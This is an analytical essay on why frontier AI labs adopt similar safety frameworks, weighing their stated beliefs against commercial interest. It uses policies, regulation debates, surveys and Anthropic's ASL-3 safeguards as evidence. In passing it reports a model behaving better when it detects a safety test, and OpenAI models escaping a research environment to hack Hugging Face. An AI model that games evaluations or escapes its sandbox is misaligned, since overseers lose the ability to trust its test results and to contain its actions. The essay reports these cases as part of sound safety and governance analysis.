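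Gradual release works best for mistakes that show up quickly and that the company can repair, such as a chatbot that flatters its users. It works badly for a model that helps someone release a pathogen, because the first mistake could kill many people. OpenAI accepts that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed. It can still hold a model back, but gradual release makes doing so an exception that somebody has to justify.

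### Can tests find the danger in time?

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all built safety policies on the assumption that testers can detect a dangerous capability before it does harm. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is typical. The company keeps a list of high-risk capabilities, models how each could lead to harm, and uses the results to guide its tests. A capability belongs on the list if it threatens national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft handles all other risks through its general risk programme.

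People who think about danger this way will find it harder to say what to do about problems like mass unemployment, which no test of a single model can reveal.

Amodei has doubts about fixed thresholds, even though Anthropic published one of the first policies that relied on them. In January he wrote that the company had repeatedly drawn lines that seemed important beforehand and silly afterwards. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if a lab gives itself a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the work, while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing from the list.

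A good result on a safety test means little if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then altered a test model's internal workings so that it no longer registered that it was being evaluated, and it behaved worse.

People who mainly fear misuse can trust thresholds for longer than people who fear a model's hidden aims, because a test for dangerous knowledge depends less on whether the model detects that it is being tested. Those who fear hidden aims have more reason to invest in interpretability, as Anthropic does.

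### Who should make labs behave

Amodei's view of regulation changed between his two essays. In January he wanted governments to begin with transparency laws, which require labs to disclose their safety practices, and he thought stronger rules would need stronger evidence of danger. By June he thought the evidence was strong enough. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says showed how frontier AI could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security through hacking.

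He now wants the US government to treat frontier models rather as it treats aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

The government could block the release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei adds that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures.

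This is a large change in policy, but the thinking behind it is much the same. In both essays, Amodei worries about the same dangers, makes a similar forecast, and wants governments to regulate only well-defined risks. He had also written in January that very strong evidence would justify strong rules. He seems to have revised mainly his expectation of how soon the danger would become visible.

The opposite view would be that market incentives and liability law are enough, because companies that sell unsafe products lose customers and get sued. Nobody would then need to approve a model before release. A lab that believed this would still pay for safeguards its customers notice, such as protection for business data, but it would see mandatory outside testing as a delay.

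There is only weak evidence that Meta believes markets will take care of safety, and even weaker evidence that the chip maker Nvidia does, though they might seem the likeliest companies to hold that view. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft signs up for European Union's AI code of conduct* (2025). Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe (quoted in AI Magazine, 2025). MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google all committed to the code. But a company can object to a particular code because it is expensive or badly drafted, without believing that markets will take care of safety.

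Google has defended existing liability law more explicitly. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes a document in which Google warns governments that the wrong liability rules might place unfair blame, stifle innovation or even reduce safety. Google wants no change to the general rules until thorough research shows that existing contract, tort and other laws have failed. This is not a claim that liability is enough, and Google signed the European code.

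Real faith in markets is easier to find outside the labs. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote Marc Andreessen's manifesto, which calls markets "a discovery machine", and read it as equating market success with moral legitimacy. Amodei disagrees fairly directly. He grants that a lab can earn some money from models that are easier to steer, but he thinks competition will make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of models acting on their own, and that only legislation can solve this.

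### Microsoft's case for putting control first

Microsoft published its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026, as Gibson (2026) reported in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. The code sets rules for the company's own models. Its overriding aim is that people keep meaningful control over AI, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. A model must not try to evade human oversight, help anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out offensive cyber operations. Microsoft asked the public for comments and planned to issue a revised version around the end of the year, for use from 2027. Because the company was not yet training models on these principles when it published them, the draft is better evidence of how Microsoft wants its beliefs to be seen than of how it builds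 models.

The code develops the idea of "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman introduced in November 2025. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes very advanced systems that tend to specialise in particular problems and stay within limits, rather than an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy. Cloud Wars quotes Suleyman as saying he is committed to human-centred AI and to faster innovation, "but in that order". Albergotti reports that Microsoft would give up some capability for the sake of control.

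OpenAI also lists human control among its principles, and no lab says it wants a system nobody can control. Microsoft is unusual in saying which goal should give way when control and capability conflict. A company that took this ranking seriously would build narrower systems and restrict what they can do without human approval. It would be unlikely to support a plan to build the most capable general system first and work out the controls afterwards.

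Amodei writes that the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude explains high-level principles at length rather than giving a long list of things to do and not do, in the hope that Claude will develop a good character and apply the principles sensibly in situations nobody foresaw. Microsoft's draft puts more weight on what a model must never do. The two companies seem to disagree about how far they can safely rely on a model's own judgement.

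In December 2025 Suleyman also pledged to stop work on any system that might "run away from us". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) quotes him calling this "kind of a novel position in the industry". It was less novel than he thought, because Anthropic's policy at the time still implied a promise to pause. But his pledge conflicts with the view that one company's pause achieves nothing. Suleyman must either expect that stopping would do some good even if other companies carried on, or believe, regardless of any forecast, that a company should refuse to build such a system whatever its rivals do.

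### What the labs have in common

These companies use a shared vocabulary when they argue with one another. De and colleagues searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "harm", "trust" and "mitigation". Starting from the top 25 results for each company, they collected 75 documents dated no later than July 2025 and coded them for recurring themes and turns of phrase.

Researchers found that the companies describe safety as a duty they share with users, governments and civil society, but leave it unclear who is accountable when harm occurs. The companies compare their work to nuclear power and aviation. They welcome regulation as long as it is light. Anthropic asked in one document for rules that are "as surgical as possible", and Amodei was still recommending "surgical" intervention in January 2026.

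The labs also treat safety as a process that nobody can finish before a model's release. Gradual release depends on this assumption, but labs with less confidence in gradual release seem to accept it too. The assumption makes it look naive to demand proof of safety before release, although regulators demand something close to that from drug makers.

De and colleagues studied official documents, which show what companies say in public, and they chose search terms that were bound to turn up talk of responsibility and mitigation. They also left out Microsoft, the company that sounds least like the others, because most of its documents addressed business customers.

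Some of the agreement comes from the older "epistemic culture" of AI safety, the habits people in the field use to decide which questions matter and what counts as an answer. Ahmed and colleagues studied this culture in 2024. According to De and colleagues, they examined how academic institutions, funding, student groups and competitions had shaped the field, and warned that it risked becoming a monoculture. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) draws on their work and traces the culture to cybernetics and transhumanism. The culture's members concentrated on the technical problem of aligning AI, and saw the future as a choice between utopia and ruin. Amodei's essays still fit this description well. He expects a century of progress in a decade if things go right, and fears "slavery and destruction" if they don't.

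Wang points out that people can define safety very differently. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination by automated systems as a safety issue, while California's 2024 bill SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and severe financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. A lab whose staff learned about safety from the culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe will tend to have the tests that SB 1047 called for, and may treat discrimination as another team's job.

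Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison helps to show what the labs' shared outlook leaves out. They asked the same four questions of all three texts:

- What future does the text describe?
- Who wins and who loses in it?
- How does AI fit into the history of technology?
- Can people still change its course?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fears a future in which power ends up with the machines themselves. Andreessen admires entrepreneurs and treats regulators as obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants marginalised communities to help shape technology and to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three narratives present AI's path as predetermined. That conclusion fits DAIR poorly, since Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say that DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable.

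None of the three texts comes from a frontier lab, and the labs mix elements of them. Amodei shares MIRI's fear of catastrophe but rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power. Like Andreessen, he thinks nobody can stop the technology, but he wants regulation that Andreessen would strongly oppose. DAIR's idea that people might decide not to build a technology that works is nearly absent from the labs' documents. Suleyman's pledge comes closest, but it covers only systems that might escape control.

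### Do employees and Chinese labs share these beliefs?

Almost all this evidence comes from executives and official documents, so it shows little about what other employees think. At least one senior person, Brundage, disagreed with OpenAI's account, but he spoke out after leaving, and people who do that are not typical of employees.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the closest thing to a survey. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. He found two clusters of opinion. People in one see AI as a controllable tool that anyone can switch off. People in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and want more caution. The table gives average answers to some of his statements, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

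| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On the first three statements, Amodei's and OpenAI's public writing resembles the safety researchers' answers, while the answers from people in industry are closer to those of academics. If lab employees thought like Field's industry respondents, only a minority of them would share their leaders' expectation that powerful and dangerous AI will arrive soon. Even so, the last row suggests that employees would not necessarily be hostile to safety work, since those respondents were the least likely to call it a waste of time.

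But the survey can't show what lab employees think. Field didn't identify who worked at a frontier lab, and only 16% of his respondents worked in industry. The industry averages are all multiples of 1/14, so they probably come from about 14 people. The safety researchers' averages probably come from about seven people, most of whom Field reached through a single fellowship programme. Lab employees may also differ from other respondents, because someone who thinks AGI is impossible has less reason to join a company that is trying to build it. The survey dates from February 2025 or earlier, and the answers about existing methods would probably be different today.

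Field also found that the respondents who worried least about AI were the least familiar with AI safety terms. He takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. But the worry could equally come first and lead people to read about AI safety.

To test Meyer and Rowan's argument inside a lab, researchers would have to ask employees both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. Field asked people only about their own views.

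There is less evidence on Chinese labs. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study in which Bareis and Katzenbach compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, though their political and economic aims differed. These national policy documents don't show whether engineers at a Chinese company trust capability thresholds, or whether its managers would hold back a model if American labs did. Amodei's case against slowing down depends heavily on whether those managers would. Checking this would require asking them what they expect American companies to do.

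## How can the effect of belief be told apart from that of commercial interest?

Most of the beliefs that labs state in public also suit them commercially. A company that sells AI gains if gradual release is the safest way to learn, if one company's pause would achieve nothing, and if safety research needs the most capable models. A simpler explanation than any in institutional theory is therefore that labs adopt safety measures that are cheap or help them sell, avoid expensive ones, and use their visions to justify the result afterwards.

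Commercial interest explains ordinary cases well. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens costs little and could spare the company a scandal, so a lab has reason to build one whatever its staff think about the future. It also has reason to avoid a six-month delay, which loses customers, and to prefer its own policy to a law, because a policy it can rewrite is cheaper. This explanation doesn't require anyone to lie, since people whose shares rise with the company's sales can sincerely come to believe that selling is safe. A survey would find that belief even if it had no effect on any decision. *Showing Ideas as Causes* (Parsons, 2002) calls ideas "Janus-faced" because they sometimes guide what people do and sometimes only rationalise a strategy chosen on other grounds.

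### Do labs want weak rules or strict ones?

Critical scholars tend to think that labs talk about safety in order to keep outside control weak. De and colleagues read the companies' safety documents as claims to authority. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, which makes building the product a qualification for judging its dangers. Google recommended self-regulation and co-regulation for "the vast majority of instances", though it granted that companies alone should not set the standards for the most contentious uses. The companies also stress how unpredictable AI is, which gives them an excuse in advance if something goes wrong. The documents show that the companies' language serves their interests, but they can't show that managers chose any particular safety measure for that reason.

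Opponents of regulation accuse at least one lab of seeking strict rules for commercial gain. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks claimed that Anthropic frightens governments into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that these rules then drive out start-ups and open-source models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation, according to Gizmodo.

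Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, and this time Amodei answered it himself (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain level, or apply only to the most advanced models.

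These exemptions are good evidence against the idea that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups with paperwork. They are weaker evidence about its motives towards OpenAI or Google, which the exemptions don't cover. If Anthropic already runs the tests a law would require, complying costs it less than it costs a rival that has yet to start. Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. This is an argument about whether regulation does harm. It doesn't establish Anthropic's motives, because a company can support a good law for selfish reasons.

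The two accusations are also hard to reconcile, since one uses self-interest to explain why labs want light rules and the other uses it to explain why a lab wants strict ones. Both could be true of different companies or different rules. But if any position a lab takes counts as evidence of self-interest, the explanation predicts nothing. Anyone who proposes it should say beforehand which measures would be profitable and over what period, and anyone who explains labs' choices by their beliefs should make similarly specific predictions.

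### Why similar behaviour proves little

A dozen companies can publish similar safety policies without thinking alike. Schneiberg and Clemens (2006) explain why in *The Typical Tools for the Job*, which reviews research on how institutions influence countries and firms. A common method was to show that organisations had become more alike and that their own characteristics did not account for it. Something outside the organisations must then have influenced them, and many researchers took it to be a shared culture. Schneiberg and Clemens accept that there was an outside influence, but not the inference that it was a shared culture. For example, firms that belong to a personnel association may be more likely to adopt certain employment policies. The association might have changed how their managers think, but it might equally have shamed them or warned them about lawsuits.

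Their discussion of railways shows how easily a researcher can mistake one influence for another. Frank Dobbin had argued that the United States, Britain and France solved the same railway problems differently because each country's political culture limited which solutions people could imagine. Gerald Berk then studied the Chicago Great Western Railway and found that Americans had a workable alternative to the usual way of organising railways, until court cases and regulatory decisions destroyed it. Those decisions therefore explain part of what had looked like a limit on people's imagination.

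Schneiberg and Clemens suggest comparing what people say in public with what they say in private, because each kind of rule should leave different traces.

| | Traces in public | Traces in private |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rule | People state the rule and conform; authorities punish breaches | Complaints, jokes and plans for getting round the rule |
| Norm | People tie the rule to wider values; a breach resembles breaking a taboo | The same values turn up in letters and diaries; alternatives seem dangerous |
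| Cognitive rule | People mention the rule but explain it less and less; breaches baffle them | Silence; anyone who raises an alternative seems irrational |

The table has no row for commercial interest, but it should leave much the same kind of evidence as a formal rule. If a lab chooses its safety measures for commercial reasons, its internal messages should contain estimates of what each measure costs and discussion of how to present the choice.

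Belief can also determine how strongly commercial interest affects an organization's decisions. Schneiberg and Clemens describe research by Patricia Thornton and a colleague on American publishers of college textbooks and scholarly books. While publishers saw their work as an editorial craft based on prestige and personal ties, competition for resources had little or no effect on who replaced their chief executives or whether they merged. From the mid-1970s they came to see publishing as a business, and the same competition then strongly affected both. This suggests comparing how labs respond to the same commercial pressure, such as a rival's release, before and after their beliefs change.

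### Five tests

Jacobs (2013) argues in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* that a belief explains a choice only if its content influenced the choice and the belief was not just a product of the material situation. By this standard, if labs expect powerful AI soon simply because their models keep improving, the improvement is the real cause of the choices they make in response, and the expectation only transmits its effect.

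Belief and interest are hard to separate because the same process often selects for both. Jacobs gives the example of a member of the US Congress from a conservative district, who probably holds conservative views and would also lose votes by abandoning them. Similarly, investors tend to fund founders who expect AI to be enormously valuable. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down on its own. A company might act this way because it believes that pausing alone achieves nothing or because it wants to keep its customers.

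The tests in the table look for situations in which the two come apart.

| Situation | Counts for belief | Counts against belief | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief changes while law and costs stay the same | Safety measures change soon afterwards | Measures stay the same, or changed first | A hidden change in costs caused both |
| Labs face the same law and market but hold different beliefs | Their measures differ in the way the beliefs predict | Their measures are the same | The labs have different customers or finances |
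| A measure goes against a lab's short-term interest | The lab adopts it and keeps it as the cost rises | The lab drops it once it becomes expensive | The lab expects a long-term gain |
| Nobody considers an option | Even people who would have gained from it never raised it | Somebody worked out its cost and rejected it | The records are incomplete |
| Labs copy a measure before anyone knows whether it works | They follow a lab they respect, with no customer or regulator asking | They wait for results, or for a demand | Copying is cheap cover if something goes wrong |

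The timing test also works in reverse, because a sincere belief should persist when costs change. Jacobs cites Judith Goldstein's study of American trade policy. After the Second World War, Congress and successive presidents kept cutting tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened and well-organised industries lobbied for protection. A belief in free trade explains this better than economic pressure does. If a lab's stated view of the danger shifts whenever its sales do, the view is probably an excuse for decisions made on commercial grounds.

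It also helps to find out who dropped an option, and when. In the 1920s, British ministers designed a pension scheme that would build up a fund, although a scheme without one would have been more popular with voters. A committee of civil servants rejected the fund because they thought politicians would spend it. The civil servants faced no elections, so winning votes is an unlikely reason for the outcome. At a lab, if the safety team abandoned a proposal before anyone in sales had seen it, fear of losing revenue is a less likely reason, unless the team was guessing what sales would say.

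Parsons would prefer to compare people who work much closer together than people at different labs do. He imagines two French diplomats in the same office in 1950, with similar backgrounds and party sympathies. One wants a federation with Germany and the other an informal partnership with Britain. They face the same pressures, so their different ideas probably explain the disagreement. He found this pattern across French parties and ministries. He argues that leaders who controlled the agenda could then build a majority for the plan they personally favoured, which became the European Economic Community.

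Two managers who disagree but work at the same lab, with the same rank and number of shares, would make a better comparison than OpenAI and Microsoft, which earn their money in different ways. The researcher would still have to show that the winning manager's belief decided the matter. Some lab leaders have the freedom that Parsons describes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. An independent trust can elect a majority of the board, and the law requires Anthropic to balance stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit. These arrangements give the leaders room to act on their beliefs at investors' expense, but don't show that they do so.

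A little arithmetic shows why costly measures make better evidence than cheap ones. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a lab's beliefs affect its safety measures and that only interest does. The numbers are invented:

- A lab would build a popular filter with a probability of 95% if beliefs matter and 90% if only interest does. Seeing the filter raises the observer's confidence in belief from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.
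- A lab would pause its training with a probability of 40% if beliefs matter and 10% if only interest does. Seeing a pause raises confidence to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10), or 80%.
- Seeing no pause lowers it only to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.90), or 40%.

The main difficulty is estimating what a lab would have done out of commercial interest alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. A company that cared only about money might also have paused after such an incident, for fear of lawsuits or a second attack. If the probability of a pause under interest alone was 30% rather than 10%, seeing one raises the observer's confidence only to 57%. A lab that made a similar sacrifice without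 a prior incident, and without telling anyone, would be much stronger evidence.

When the records are good, an argument that nobody made can be evidence of the effect of belief. In his research on the German pension scheme of 1889, Jacobs found that officials thought of it as insurance and discussed it that way. In the records of closed-door discussions he studied, nobody mentioned that a later government might raid the fund, though its opponents would have gained by saying so. Political misuse wiped out the fund within 30 years. Officials elsewhere who thought of pensions as redistribution often raised this danger, so it was not too obscure to notice.

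Copying is the weakest of the five tests, because managers may copy only to protect themselves from blame. How a measure spreads gives a little more evidence of why labs adopt it. American companies in the 1980s picked up new defences against takeovers from firms that shared their directors or were nearby, according to research that Schneiberg and Clemens describe. If a safety test spreads when employees change jobs, but not when labs compete for the same customers, ideas probably explain its spread.

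### Can people take a belief for granted while they argue about it?

Schneiberg and Clemens expect people to stop fighting over a rule once it has become legitimate, and to stop explaining it once they take it for granted. People in AI constantly fight over their rules and explain them, so by this standard much of what the labs say about gradual release or the timing of powerful AI is ordinary opinion and should not be called a cognitive rule.

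Parsons's partial answer is that people can disagree openly while sharing ideas that nobody mentions, as French politicians could argue about Europe while sharing ideas about democracy and capitalism. Sacks and Amodei seem to be in a similar position. Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". Both men therefore assume that it will be extremely powerful, and both worry about China getting ahead. If they take anything for granted, it is these shared views rather than the case for or against a regulator.

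This answer can be applied too easily, since any two people who argue share some premise. A researcher should first name the premise, then look for someone who denies it and see whether people who hold it argue back or are only puzzled. The premise might also be true, and Jacobs's standard would then rule it out as an independent cause.

### Are beliefs in people's heads the right thing to look for?

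The economists Arthur Denzau and Douglass North described institutions as "shared mental models", meaning similar pictures of the world in many people's heads. Petracca and Gallagher (2025), in *Norms are relational*, think it is a mistake to locate institutions in people's heads. They use "norm" for social rules in general and call an institution cognitive when people actively use it to think and solve problems, as judges and lawyers use the legal system.

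Petracca and Gallagher base their argument on the example of a traffic warden at a crossroads. If the rule is a mental model, there must be a copy of it in the warden's head and in every driver's, and more copies in law books and driving manuals. They consider so many copies unnecessary and say the rule exists in what the warden, drivers and pedestrians do together. When a passer-by holds up a hand because there are children in the road, most drivers stop, though no rule tells them to obey her.

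At a lab, the equivalent might be the meeting that decides on a release. Perhaps the product manager always speaks first, and the safety team's report is an appendix. People with quite different views of AI could follow this procedure and reach the same decisions. This can be tested when a lab replaces most of the people but keeps the procedure. If its choices stay the same, the procedure matters more than anyone's beliefs.

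The critique is a good reason to study meetings as well as essays, but it applies less well to beliefs about rivals. Unlike the driver who can see the warden's hand, a lab usually can't see whether a competitor is about to release a model. Its managers have to estimate what the competitor will do, and in the earlier two-lab calculation, that estimate determines whether they wait.

### Few companies and many audiences

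Most of these tests need evidence that outsiders don't have. There are also only about a dozen companies to compare, so even a clear pattern is weak evidence. If two of the five labs with fuller safety frameworks held a certain belief, and two of the five adopted a certain measure, they would be the same two labs one time in ten by chance alone. The companies also watch one another, so the five labs aren't independent cases.

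What the companies publish depends on who will read it. The risk section of Anthropic's share filing runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, so these warnings may not reflect sincere fear. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. A company selling shares has reasons to sound alarmed and reasons to sound calm, so the filing is poor evidence of what Anthropic's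 managers think.

Private records would be better, but few are available, and they have their own problems. Jacobs points out that people also choose their arguments to persuade colleagues in private, and that someone decides which records to keep and release.

Finally, many things that could affect safety measures change at once. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models. In July OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. By August Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen to $65 billion, from $47 billion in May, and the company was preparing to sell shares. Anyone who attributes a lab's new safety measure that summer to a change of belief has to rule out all of these as causes. The record is also short. The first frontier safety policy dates from September 2023, whereas Goldstein could follow trade policy for more than a century, including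 two periods of several decades in which a single idea dominated.

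## Why did rival labs adopt similar safety frameworks?

In September 2023 Anthropic was the only company with a frontier safety framework. By March 2025 eleven others had one, including its competitors OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They may have been copying Anthropic, keeping a promise to governments or preparing for laws they expected. They may also have shared a belief that a company can measure a model's dangers in time to prevent harm. The dates and contents of the frameworks help distinguish these explanations.

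### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, called the frameworks' basic structure an "if-then commitment". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives his formula: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. A company that makes such a commitment needs a threshold that describes a dangerous capability and a test that shows whether a model has it. If the model does, the company can't go any further until it has a safeguard that works.

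METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could guide would-be terrorists through making a bioweapon. The developer would have to make sure that nobody could get such help or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that couldn't prevent misuse would not release the model, even to its own staff, and one that couldn't prevent theft would stop building further models of that kind until its security improved.

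Anthropic grouped its commitments into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, describes four levels. ASL-1 covers systems with little or no risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covers the chatbots of that time. A model reaches ASL-3 when it becomes practically useful for a catastrophic attack, for example with a biological weapon. ASL-4 begins roughly when AI can act alone at a near-human level or becomes the world's main source of a serious security threat.

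Amodei also said that a lab should decide all this in advance because nobody can tell when a model will acquire a particular skill, even though AI's overall progress is predictable. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket boost.

### From test to safeguard

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A model crosses the relevant threshold, CBRN-3, if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

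According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the threshold not to need these protections. But that model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic began preparing the protections before it knew whether its next model would need them. The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of those tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. These results did not prove that a science graduate could make a weapon with its help.

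Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains how the company chose safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without a clear test result. Its policy called for the stronger ASL-3 safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had not determined this for Opus 4, so it switched the safeguards on, kept testing, and said it might remove them later. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved only modestly, under the older ASL-2 rules.

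The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block dangerous exchanges. To train them, Anthropic described forbidden, borderline and harmless uses and generated artificial examples of each. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. They targeted long series of questions because experts had told Anthropic that a weapon-maker would need help over a long period rather than a single fact. The company also paid people to find ways around the classifiers and exempted some vetted customers from them. To protect the model's weights, it limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes stealing such large files slow.

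So the commitment did produce safeguards by the time of the release. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would give up for safety, because the classifiers needed only moderate extra computing power and Anthropic (2026) later described the burden of the ASL-3 safeguards on its operations as reasonable. Commercial interest alone could therefore explain why Anthropic adopted the safeguards.

### Twelve frameworks in eighteen months

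| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes its general proposal |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the British government's request |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments |
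| February 2025 | The Paris AI summit, the deadline set in Seoul |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve companies with a framework |

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) are voluntary. The 16 companies that first signed them promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

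### A common outline with different thresholds

METR compared the twelve frameworks again in December 2025, checking each for nine elements. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

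Six frameworks had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere's had four. METR's comparison began in August 2024 as a description of what the first three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had in common, so unsurprisingly those three still have all nine. The differences among the nine later frameworks are more informative.

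Even companies that set a threshold for biological weapons don't set the same one.

| Company | What the model would have to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help novices create a known biological or chemical threat | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe extra harm | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | Enable a non-expert to produce and use a weapon reliably | Other public research and tools |
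| xAI | Answer at least 1 in 20 restricted questions | Nothing |

OpenAI compares its models against a fixed baseline, so its threshold stays the same as AI spreads. Amazon's threshold could move if the "tools" in its comparison include rivals' models, because a dangerous release by one company would then make the next company's model look less dangerous. xAI counts the answers a model gives rather than measuring what it is able to do. A model that understood pathogens perfectly but refused to discuss them would pass xAI's test, while under Anthropic's policy its knowledge alone would trigger stronger safeguards.

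The companies also list different dangers. Cohere includes discriminatory outputs and insecure computer code, and Nvidia includes unlawful discrimination on a large scale. In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* listed persuasion first among the risks its new team would track. About 70% of the outsiders who entered its competition to identify overlooked dangers also emphasised persuasion. Yet the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation five months later in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

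### Did the others copy Anthropic?

Anthropic wanted other labs to adopt frameworks like its own. In September 2023 it offered its safety policy as inspiration to other companies, hoping for a "race to the top" in which labs compete to strengthen their safeguards instead of cutting them. In 2026 it reported some success, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", though DeepMind took eight. It also said that some companies had built classifiers against bioweapons much like its own, which would mean that they copied a working safeguard as well as a document.

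Williams and Freund, two researchers at the institute GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many of the 11 companies that followed modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But the first two, OpenAI and DeepMind, copied the logic more than the design. OpenAI scored each model from low to critical in several categories of risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), it would release only models that scored medium or lower, and would stop developing a model if it couldn't bring the risk below critical. DeepMind set separate levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* notes that both companies rated individual capabilities, while Anthropic's levels are broader. METR had been advising several parties before it published its proposal, so some of the resemblance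 may come from a shared adviser.

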